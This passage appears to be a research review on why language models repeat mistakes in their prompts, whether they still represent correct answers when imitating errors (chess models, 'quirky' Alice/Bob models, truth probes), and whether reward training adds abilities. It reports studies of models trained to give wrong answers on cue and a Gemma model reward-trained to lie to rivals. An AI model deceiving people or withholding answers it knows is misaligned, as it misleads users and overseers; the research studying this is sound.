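Removing the late attention heads gave almost all of the benefit. The result was less clear in other models. In the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX, removing the late heads slightly lowered accuracy when the prompt contained false labels.

Halawi and colleagues suspected a small group of heads that find earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. They call these false induction heads, after the induction heads that other researchers had found to continue repeated patterns. If the new item is "beet", such a head gives most weight to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". If those labels all say "sport", it makes "sport" more likely. To find such heads, the researchers gave each one a score:

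score = A_same − A_other / (L − 1)

A_same is the head's total attention to labels that follow items of the same class, A_other is its total attention to the remaining labels, and L is the number of possible labels. With three labels, a head that puts 60 percent of its attention on the first group and 20 percent on the second scores 0.6 − 0.2/2, or 0.5. A head that spreads its attention evenly over examples from balanced classes scores about zero.

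They picked the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1 percent of the total, and set their output to zero. The gap in accuracy between true and false prompts shrank by an average of 38.9 percent, and accuracy with correct labels barely changed. Removing five random heads had little effect. The researchers had chosen the heads using only a toy dataset of objects like the beet, yet removing them helped across the 14 real tasks. This is strong evidence that the heads help cause the false answers. But more than 60 percent of the gap remained, so either other parts of the network also contribute or zeroing a head does some damage of its own.

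Following the false labels may not be a mistake. If every plant has the label "sport", the prompt may be using the word in a new way, and a helpful model should follow it. Halawi and colleagues tested whether the ordinary meaning of the labels matters by replacing "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" in film reviews. Early layers did better than chance with the real words but not with the letters, so the ordinary meaning affects the computation, but this doesn't show that the user would want the model to use that meaning.

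### Three explanations compared

Mistakes in a prompt could lead to more mistakes in at least three ways. The model may infer from them that a careless author is writing, it may copy them, or the unusual input may disrupt its processing. All three explanations predict lower accuracy, but researchers can distinguish them by the content of the new mistakes.

If a mistake in the prompt only disrupts the model, its wrong answers should be scattered. If the model infers a careless author, it should make various mistakes, including ones that don't appear in the prompt. If it copies, it should repeat the same mistake. The match rates on GPQA-Diamond favour copying, especially because the researchers chose the earlier wrong answer at random and the models' answers became more uniform. Halawi's results with wrong labels also favour copying, and removing the five heads shows that copying has a causal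 role. The careless-author explanation also doesn't easily explain why answers stay close to a draft that the prompt explicitly calls wrong.

Copying explains the running-total task less well. The correct total changes at every turn, so a model can't make its next mistake by repeating an earlier answer. It must be generalising from the earlier errors, which fits an inference about a careless speaker. A conversation with dozens of wrong sums is also unusual, so it may be disrupting the model. One test would be to give the model an equally strange history in which every total is correct. Another would be to attribute the wrong totals to a different speaker, which should restore the model's accuracy if it is inferring who is careless.

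The Codex result is also consistent with the model inferring something about the code's author, because the buggy examples solved different problems and offered no wrong answer to copy. But Codex could have copied a type of bug, such as starting a count at one instead of zero. Chen and colleagues measured how often the new functions worked, which doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Comparing the types of bugs in the new functions with those in the prompt would help.

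### Base and post-trained models

The evidence from base models consists of the Codex and buggy-completion studies and the eight base models in Halawi's experiment. All the models in the 2025 and 2026 studies were post-trained, so the effect outlasts post-training, but these studies can't show how much of it comes from pretraining. Halawi's experiment is more useful here because it tested GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX both with and without instruction tuning. Stopping early improved the answers to prompts with false labels in both cases.

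Post-training could also contribute, because human raters often prefer answers that agree with them, and a model trained on their preferences may learn to accept a user's mistakes. This doesn't explain why models also repeat mistakes attributed to the assistant. Nam and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 56 controversial claims. The models switched sides in 28 percent of answers after the assistant had apparently taken the opposite view, compared with 18 percent after the user had.

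Further training by reward can make a model more or less easily misled by mistakes in the prompt. The post-trained Qwen2.5-3B answered 72 percent of a set of school science questions correctly when the user made a wrong suggestion. After ordinary reward training on similar questions, its score in the same test fell to 14 percent. It scored 92 percent when Nam and colleagues put deliberate mistakes into the training prompts and rewarded correct answers. Ordinary reward training did not have this harmful effect on the other two models they trained, but adding mistakes to the training prompts improved those models' scores on these questions too.

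## What the model still represents when it answers wrongly

When a model imitates an error in its prompt, it may no longer represent the right answer, or it may still represent it but write something else. Halawi's results with falsely labeled examples suggest that the base model GPT-J often still represented the right answer, since it was more accurate when stopped partway through its layers.

The two cases are hard to separate in ordinary text, because nobody can say exactly what a mediocre essayist knows. They are easier to separate in chess, where ratings measure how well people play and a strong program can identify the best move in almost any position.

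### A chess model that imitates weak players

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studies Maia-2, a neural network that predicts which chess move a human player with a given rating would make. The network divides ratings into eleven groups, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. When set to a low rating, it has to reproduce beginners' mistakes. An experimenter can change the rating while keeping the board and the network's weights the same.

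The researchers collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest setting, finds the best move at the highest, and switches only once in between. A move counted as a blunder if it cut the player's estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

They then defined 172 chess concepts that a program can check from the board alone. Most concern a single square, such as whether the player has a piece on e4 with more attackers than defenders. Others include forks, where one piece attacks two more valuable ones, and pins, where a piece shields its own king from attack. For each concept and rating group, they trained linear probes on Maia-2's activations. Half the test positions contained the concept, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

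Average probe accuracy was 96 percent and hardly changed with the rating. For a typical concept, the standard deviation across ratings was 0.57 percentage points. Probes also worked at ratings they had not been trained on, and those trained at the highest rating were still about 93 percent accurate at the lowest. If Maia-2 played badly because it no longer represented threats and pins, probe accuracy should have fallen along with the quality of its moves.

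Jiao and colleagues next tried to get better moves out of the same activations. They retrained only the output layer, which holds 8.2 percent of the network's weights and turns its final activations into a score for each move. They trained a separate version of this layer for each of 71 concepts, on positions where the best move dealt with the concept and the low-rated move did not.

They also tried steering Maia-2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features, and amplified the features most closely associated with each concept. The table shows how often Maia-2 chose the best move in new positions of the same kind.

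| Rating setting | Original | With steering | With retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining the output layer removed most of the difference between low and high ratings. Steering had a smaller effect, but amplifying random features raised accuracy in the lowest band only to 16.3 percent, so the choice of features mattered.

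### Recovered or newly taught?

The new output layers learned from examples of the best move, so their success could come from that training rather than from recovering information already in the activations. Jiao and colleagues tested this by training output layers only on activations from the highest rating, where the original layer already chose the best move. Even without training on low-rated activations, these layers chose the best move 80.0 percent of the time in the lowest band. An output layer of this kind can only weigh and add up the numbers it receives, so it can't look ahead in the game. This is good evidence that the low-rated activations contain enough information to pick the best move in these positions.

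This result is weaker evidence that Maia-2 has a general ability to play well that it doesn't use when given a low rating. Each output layer dealt with positions where the same kind of action was correct. If the best move always captures a poorly defended piece on e4, a layer could score well just by favouring captures on e4. At least 27 of the 71 concepts concern control of a single square. When the researchers tried each layer on positions chosen for other concepts, it did worse on average than the original layer in every band except the lowest. They take this to mean that each layer draws on knowledge of its own concept, but a layer that had only learned to favour one kind of move would produce the same result. Training one output layer on all the positions together would be a better test.

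The study used only positions where Maia-2 finds the best move at its highest setting, so it can't show how many of the model's other mistakes come from missing knowledge.

Maia-2's design makes the steady probe results less surprising. One part of the network encodes the board before the rating has any effect, and the rating then changes only how the attention layers combine the encoded features. All 172 concepts are facts about the current board, and a network is unlikely to discard the fact that a rook is under attack just because a weak player might overlook it. Plans several moves deep might be more sensitive to the rating, but the concepts don't cover them.

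Maia-2 is also not a language model. It receives the board as a grid of numbers and the rating as an explicit setting, whereas a language model has to infer both the situation and the writer's skill from text alone. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that language models use the same mechanism.

### A chess model trained on text

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, studied a model closer to a base model, a small transformer with 50 million weights that he trained to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million online chess games. Nobody gave it the rules, but 99.8 percent of its moves were legal.

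The model also learned information about the players. A linear probe classified White as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy. A probe on the same network with random weights reached 69.3 percent, so some of this information is easy to extract from the text without training the network.

The model scored 69.6 percent against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish, with a draw counting as half a win. When each game began with 20 random moves, its score dropped to 16.7 percent. This fits the author-inference account, because random moves look like the work of bad players. The skill probe classified 99.4 percent of games with random openings as low-skill.

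Karvonen then computed a skill vector by comparing the model's activations in 2,000 games between strong players with those in 2,000 games between weak ones. Adding this vector raised the score after random openings from 16.7 to 43.2 percent, which restored half of what the model had lost. Subtracting a skill vector in games with a normal opening lowered the score from 69.6 to 11.9 percent.

This experiment is better evidence of an unused ability than the retrained output layers are. The skill vector is the same for every position and can't encode the best move for any particular one, so the knowledge needed to choose better moves must already have been in the network. The vector also did little after a normal opening, where the score rose only to 72.3 percent, so it doesn't improve play equally everywhere.

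The other half of the loss may instead occur because the model is worse at handling positions reached after 20 random moves, which look unlike anything in normal games. The skill probe was trained on games between people, so its estimates for these games may also be less reliable.

### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to give wrong answers on cue. They took eight base models from the Pythia, Llama 2 and Mistral families, with 410 million to 12 billion weights, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training answers were correct when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and contained a systematic error when "Bob" appeared. In the addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit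 is one too high.

The researchers trained probes to recognise correct answers in Alice's prompts and then applied them to Bob's. They measured the results with AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true item a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score near 0 means that the probe ranks the items backwards. To compare probes across question sets, they calculated

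share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe that has learned Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained and tested on Alice's correct answers. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between them. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's difficult ones. The floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87 and the best probe scored 0.79, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap.

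Probes on the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed Bob's answer. The later layers still represented the truth, however, since a probe trained on Bob's own prompts with the correct labels could recover the right answer from the final layer almost as well as in Alice's prompts.

The models apparently went on representing the right answer even when they didn't need it to imitate Bob. In one set of questions, the task is to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not". The best method recovered 86 percent of the gap there in the harder test, compared with 81 percent for addition, where the model needs to compute the true sum even to make Bob's mistake. Training may still have made this result likely, because the model had to keep producing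 correct answers for Alice.

Quirky models are an artificial case, because the names signal exactly when to be wrong. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) studied the ordinary mistakes of two base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, without fine-tuning them. It compared the models' answers on three sets of questions with those of linear probes. The probes were more accurate on all three, but mostly because their confidence matched their accuracy better. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were rare in two of the sets.

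Such cases were more common in the third set, CREAK, which asks whether everyday factual claims are true. GPT-J's answers were right 50.4 percent of the time, and its probe was right 71.0 percent of the time. But GPT-J did only about as well as guessing on these true-or-false questions, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt might have changed the result considerably. Their study gives little reason to believe that a base model usually represents the right answer when it makes an ordinary mistake.

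### Truth probes under role play

In 1882, Charles Darwin would probably have agreed that light waves travel through a luminiferous aether. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests whether a model playing Darwin also comes to represent this claim as true. The study used two post-trained models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, and 15 historical characters, of which ten were real people and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

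For each character, the researchers compared false statements the character would have believed with false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. A linear probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements, scored each statement at its last token. The researchers scaled the scores so that 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones.

A prompt describing the character was enough to change how the models answered. All of Llama's replies to questions about its identity fitted the character. Yet the probe scores for the character's false beliefs stayed close to those for the other falsehoods. They differed slightly in the expected direction, by 0.033 on Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1.

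Fine-tuning Llama on 300 answers in character raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. Open Character Training, a more thorough method that also trains the model on descriptions of itself in character, raised them by 0.12 or 0.20 relative to the other falsehoods, depending on the layer. Training that caused emergent misalignment raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the statements and baselines differ.

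The researchers also checked whether the models would defend the false beliefs. They presented a claim as the model's own statement and had the user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The lightly fine-tuned Llama defended the character's false beliefs 14 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for claims that were both true and acceptable to the character. After Open Character Training, Llama defended the false beliefs 62 percent of the time. The lightly fine-tuned model's low rate supports the probe finding that light role play does little to change what the model treats as true.

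One weakness is that the probe was trained on plain text but tested on statements in chat format. On those statements, it still separated true from false at layer 56 of Llama but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. The higher figure for Open Character Training, from layer 56, is therefore more trustworthy than the lower one, from layer 30.

### Truth probes over a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, obtained a very different result, mainly with Gemma 3 27B, another post-trained model. They asked yes-or-no questions, supplied each possible answer in turn, and read the model's activations at the word "yes" or "no". They then computed

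margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the correct answer to question q, a⁻ is the wrong one, and the sum runs over all questions. A positive margin means the probe scores the correct answers as more factual overall than the wrong ones.

Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The margin for basic science questions became negative. But a probe trained only on normal conversations may have learned which answer the model is supposed to give, which is usually also the true one. The researchers therefore trained a second probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, so it had to recognise the true answer in both cases.

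They applied this second probe to two existing conversations, which they replayed as if Gemma had written the replies. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin stayed positive throughout for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. Gemma's answers changed in the same way. After the chakra conversation, it still got 95 percent of the general questions right, but its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78 percent to zero.

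The changes could reverse quickly. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin went back and forth as Gemma took each side. The margin moved part of the way back after a request to review the chakra conversation for problems and a self-critical reply. Two science-fiction stories, one about a civilisation inside the sun and the other about a language model that becomes conscious, had much less effect on questions about their subjects, even though Gemma had supposedly written them. The margin also reversed in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma, but changed little in the 4-billion-weight version.

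### Why the two studies might disagree

Both studies used post-trained models and linear probes, but they differed in almost everything else.

| | Sturgeon and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
| Source of the role | A description, biographical answers or further training | A conversation in which the model has already played the role |
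| Test items | Statements about science, history and other subjects | Questions about the topic of the conversation |
| Where the probe reads | The end of the statement | The answer "yes" or "no" |
| What the probe learned from | True and false statements outside a chat | General questions, with and without opposite day |

The role may explain part of the difference. Sturgeon's prompts describe who Darwin is, but the model hasn't spent several turns arguing for the aether. In the chakra conversation, the model's earlier replies contain the false claims. Models tend to repeat answers they have apparently given before, and a similar process may affect their activations. The weak effect of stories also suggests that it matters whether the model has asserted a claim or only written about it.

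The questions may matter too. There is no agreed answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences), so a change in how the model represents the question is hard to call a loss of truth. This applies less easily to the chakra questions, whose right answers the researchers expected to be less ambiguous.

The probes may also measure different things. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a simple game. The prompt contains a secret number, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true number and a rival the opposite one. In conversations with allies, the true number and the number the model should report are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn to read either one. With a rival, the two numbers differ, so a probe that reads the number the model should report will look like a truth probe with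 its outputs reversed.

Jayabahu used rewards to train a version of Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, meaning it got the ranking almost completely backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate why the first one failed. But the second probe's result shows that activations can still contain information about the truth when another probe gets it backwards.

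Lampinen's opposite-day training removes the simplest form of this ambiguity, but another may remain. On opposite day, the speaker knows the real answer and is only pretending, so the true answer and the speaker's sincere opinion are the same in every training example. A probe that tracked the speaker's opinion would give correct results for general science, reverse on chakras when the speaker believes in them, and switch sides during an argument. It would also change little after a story, because an author doesn't have to believe the plot. These predictions match the results well, but nobody has yet confirmed that the probe tracks the speaker's opinion.

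Sturgeon's data give this explanation some support. A probe distinguished with 95 percent accuracy between falsehoods a character would believe and falsehoods the character would reject, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's. A model can therefore represent what a character believes separately from what is true. To test the explanation on the chakra conversation, a researcher could train a probe on the correct answers to some of the topic questions within that conversation and try it on the rest. If the probe succeeded, the model would still be representing the truth. Running both kinds of probe on a long conversation in which the model plays Darwin and defends the aether would show how much the results depend on the probing method.

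### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

Even if a probe definitely detected the truth, that wouldn't show that the model uses it. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt states the secret number, so the probe may only be detecting a stored copy that doesn't affect the answer.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) tested how a truthfulness probe relates to the model's output by disabling different parts of the small model Gemma-2-2B. Disabling the parts that contributed only to the output changed the model's answer every time but left the probe's score almost unchanged, lowering it by only 0.03 from about 42. The answer and the probe's score are not independent, however, since disabling the parts that contributed to both lowered the score by 93 percent and changed the answer in 67 percent of cases.

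A probe may also stop tracking truth when the subject changes, even without role play. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines well-known truth probes by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark. On most of their datasets, a classifier given only the wording did little better than chance, so the probes were detecting more than wording. But in a 13-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another was only 7 percent accurate on statements that one number is smaller. In a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 55 percent.

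Changing the activations gives better evidence that a model uses what it represents. Karvonen subtracted a piece from his chess model's internal representation of the board but left the text of the game unchanged. Without this edit, only about 41 percent of the model's moves were legal on a board without that piece, because the model often tried to move it. With the edit, 92 percent were legal, so the model was using its representation of the board to choose moves.

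Such interventions give less consistent results for truth in language models. Lampinen and colleagues identified a direction in Gemma's activations just before it answered. Pushing the activations in that direction made Gemma more likely to say "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same push made it more likely to say "no" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, the push still made it more likely to say "yes" to questions about consciousness. In Sturgeon's experiment, the lightly fine-tuned models were more likely to defend false beliefs that the probe had scored higher, but the correlation was only 0.21.

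## Whether abilities are already present before post-training

Karvonen's chess model played badly after a random opening, although the same weights could produce better moves. In July 2020 the pseudonymous writer Gwern gave users of GPT-3, a base model, a general rule for such cases: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Gwern eventually found a prompt and sampling settings that worked in most cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail.

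The reason for the rule is that one correct translation shows GPT-3 can translate that sentence under at least one prompt, while showing that it can't would require ruling out every other prompt, setting and random draw. A wrong translation may only mean that the prompt suggested the translator was poor. GPT-3's earnest answers to nonsense questions are hard to interpret for the same reason.

Both halves of the rule need qualifying. A correct answer doesn't always prove knowledge, because it may be a lucky guess or copied from the prompt. And enough failures must count as evidence against an ability, because otherwise the claim that a model has it could never be disproved.

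### Counting successes over many tries

Researchers often measure abilities with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. The formula is the same as for the chance of at least one toxic continuation, with p now standing for the probability of solving a problem on each independent try:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem in 1 percent of tries, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The score for a whole test is the average of these chances over its problems.

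Since nobody knows p exactly, researchers estimate pass@k from n recorded tries, of which c were correct:

estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If one of four tries was correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50 percent.

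Guessing can also produce a high pass@k. A model that picks at random among four options is right 25 percent of the time, so its pass@k over 16 tries is 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or about 99 percent. A high pass@k is therefore weak evidence of ability unless it is well above what guessing would achieve in the same number of tries. This is less of a concern for programming problems, because a random program almost never passes a full set of tests. In mathematics, lucky guesses are more likely. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and guessing uniformly at random would find the right one 64 percent of the time in 1,024 tries. Someone has to read the working to tell whether a model solved such a problem or guessed the answer.

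Which of two models scores higher can also depend on how many tries they get at each problem. Suppose one model has a 10 percent chance of solving any problem in a test on each try, while another always solves 60 percent of the problems and never solves the rest. With one try, the first model averages 10 percent and the second scores 60 percent. With 64 tries, the first solves nearly every problem, while the second still solves 60 percent.

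### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of crossover in real models. The paper studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind many recent reasoning models. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable.

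The mathematics experiments all started from base models, which were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The reward-trained versions solved more problems with one try, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. Programming and problems with images showed the same pattern, but the starting models in those experiments had already had some post-training.

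To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the working for problems that a model solved less than 5 percent of the time. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model and the trained model each reached the right answer to 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. On AIME, the base model had sound working for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six. The samples are small, but they make guessing an unlikely explanation for the base models' success.

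Training appears to have redistributed probability. After training, more problems had success rates near 100 percent and fewer had rates of 10 or 20 percent, but more also had a rate of zero. In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. Reward training makes a model's output less varied, which partly explains the drop. But when Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature to restore variety, it still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many tries.

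They don't claim that post-training can never add abilities. Distillation, which trains a base model on worked solutions from a stronger model, raised pass@k at every k. They also leave open whether a model given much more reward training would eventually surpass its base model. This matters because the leading companies train their models on a far larger scale than was used for the openly available models in this study.

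Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, found 29 school mathematics problems that the small base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after reward training. When they sampled from the base model instead, it solved 23.5 percent of the problems on one try, 91 percent within 16 tries and all 29 within 64.

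Some apparent gains in reasoning may be gains in formatting. In a second model, the post-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Du and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was right and in the required wrapper. Reward training raised this score from 5.0 to 17.5 percent. Steering the original model along directions linked to features such as step breaks and answer markers raised it to 19.2 percent. Accuracy changed much less when the graders ignored the wrapper. But 2,000 further steps of reward training raised even this lenient score from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, which suggests a modest gain in reasoning as well.

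### Better answers without training

If reward training mainly makes good answers more probable, better sampling should bring some of the same gains without changing the weights. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this on base models. Its method aims to sample whole replies in proportion to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the probability the model assigns to reply x and α = 4. This favours replies that already have a high probability under the model.

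Lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution one token at a time, which is different from sharpening the distribution over whole replies. Suppose a model can write only three replies. One starts with "A" and has a probability of 40 percent, and the other two start with "B" and have 30 percent each. At a temperature of 1/4, the model picks the first token in proportion to 0.4⁴ for "A" and 0.6⁴ for "B", so the "A" reply comes up 16 percent of the time. Sharpening whole replies by the same power gives a weight of 0.4⁴ to the "A" reply and 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ to the two "B" replies, so the "A" reply comes up 61 percent of the time. The difference matters in reasoning because a likely first step may lead to many mediocre solutions while a less likely one leads to a single good one.

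The sampler approximates the result because there are too many possible replies to list. It picks a random point in its draft, rewrites everything after it, and compares the model's probabilities for the two versions. It always accepts a rewrite that is probable enough and sometimes accepts a less probable one. The table gives single-try accuracy on mathematics, programming and science tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model. The reward training used only mathematics.

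| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpening whole replies | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reward training | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Sampling the base model at low temperature was enough to close two thirds of its gap with the reward-trained model in mathematics, so comparing a trained model with ordinary samples from its base model can greatly exaggerate what training added. Sharpening whole replies closed most of the rest. This method needed about nine times as many tokens, but it used no reward or answer key to choose replies, so it can't have taught the model any mathematics. Its pass@k was also higher than the reward-trained model's at every k above 1.

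### Two tokens that start the reasoning

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed only the first two tokens of a base model's reply and let it write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the tokens were a full stop with two line breaks, then "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42 to 78 percent, compared with 75 percent for a version trained directly from the base model with reinforcement learning. For the base version of Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright" and a comma raised accuracy from 72 to 87 percent, about as high as reinforcement learning did.

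The researchers found these cues by listing 20 openings that the model was already fairly likely to write. For each opening, they sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems, then chose the opening whose answers agreed with one another most, so they didn't need to know which answers were right. Each model then used the same cue for every problem in five tests, including one of programming. A choice among 20 openings carries less than five bits of information, far too little to encode solutions to hundreds of problems, so the result is very strong evidence that the ability was already in the weights.

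To see what reward training changes, Wang and colleagues split the probability of a reply into two factors:

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

Reward training raised the probability of opening with the cue, given the problem, from 14 to 65 percent in Olmo and from 4 to 58 percent in Qwen. The base and trained models' predictions differed most over the first two tokens. After that, they were similar when both models were given the same preceding text. When Olmo's base model continued openings written by its trained version, it was about as accurate as that version.

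Longer replies explain only part of the benefit. The cue raised the average length of Olmo's replies from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings produced replies twice that long and scored worse than no cue. The cue also helped when the researchers cut all replies off at the same length, at cutoffs of 1,000 tokens or more.

"Okay" probably works because of Olmo's training text. Near the end of pretraining, in a stage called mid-training, the model learned to predict a selected mixture of text that included machine-written examples of step-by-step reasoning. "Okay" opened 83 percent of these examples. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of this mixture and repeated mid-training with it. With "Chicken" as the second token, accuracy rose from 2.4 percent to 37.2 percent. The model trained on the unedited text had responded to the same opening by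 inventing a problem about chicken nuggets.

"Okay" still gave 38.3 percent accuracy after this edit, probably because it was already a useful cue before mid-training. To break the link, the researchers also replaced "Question:" with "Okay" in short question-and-answer documents. The model then responded to the cue by writing another question, and its accuracy fell to 0.2 percent. In a separate run, they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose". "Think duck duck goose" then gave 17 percent accuracy, slightly more than "Think step by step" gave in the same model.

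These edits moved the trigger for reasoning from one phrase to another but didn't create the ability, since the training text contained the examples of reasoning either way. The results fit the idea that a model uses its context as evidence about what kind of document it is continuing. Olmo wrote phrases about checking its work in 97 percent of replies that opened with "Okay" and in 5 percent of those that opened with "To", an opening more typical of textbook solutions. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph nearly doubled accuracy, but inserting it later made the model less accurate than it was with no cue.

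The finding may not extend to every base model. Wang and colleagues found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B among the openings they tested. The phrase "before post-training" also means different things for different models. Olmo's base model was trained partly on reasoning written by other models, while GPT-3 in 2020 had no comparable training text.

### Evidence that reward training adds abilities

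For most models, nobody can say exactly which problems the pretraining text covered. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this by pretraining small models from scratch on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses couldn't inflate the scores.

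On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reward training raised accuracy on a single try but never raised pass@128. This matches the crossover studies. But reward training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and also on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed. The largest gain was 42 percent. Training on the hardest problems helped much less, because the model had too few successes to learn from.

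A similar threshold appeared when the researchers changed the setting of the problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. When the new setting made up 0.1 percent or less of the pretraining text, reward training failed to transfer the model's skills to it. When two-operation problems in that setting made up 1 percent, the skills transferred even to problems with 20 operations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Yue's team found no new abilities because that team tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining already covers well.

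Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, started reward training much earlier. They pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens and tried reward training on copies saved along the way. Reward training after only 4 billion tokens raised accuracy on school mathematics from about 2 to 18 percent and also raised pass@32. Pass@32 fell slightly only when the model had first trained on worked solutions to the same problems. The researchers suspect that training on worked solutions, rather than the rewards, keeps a model from finding new solutions.

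That explanation doesn't easily fit the results of Yue and colleagues, whose mathematics runs also applied rewards directly to base models. The two studies may differ because a crossover that takes hundreds of tries would not appear within 32 tries. Qwen's base models also had far more pretraining, so they may have had less to learn. Bansal and colleagues found that some early runs failed to improve, and their figures for the early copies leave those runs out. About a fifth of their pretraining text was mathematics, which probably made early success easier.

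Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, distinguishes between two things a model might have before reward training: the skills that a solution requires and a realistic chance of producing a complete solution. Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, so 41385 becomes 13854. Operation G adds three to the first digit, so 41385 becomes 71385, with 9 wrapping round to 2. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both F and G.

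Three small models first learned F and G separately from worked examples, and then performed each almost perfectly. Some copies were also trained on 100 or 300 examples that combined F and G. All the models therefore had further training before reward training began, and one of the three had started as a post-trained assistant. The table shows pass@64 on 150 new problems before and after reward training.

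| Model | F and G separately | Plus 100 combined examples | Plus 300 combined examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 18.0% → 48.2% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 50.0% | 63.3% → 99.1% | 98.7% → 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0% → 0% | 7.3% → 32.2% | 53.3% → 97.1% |

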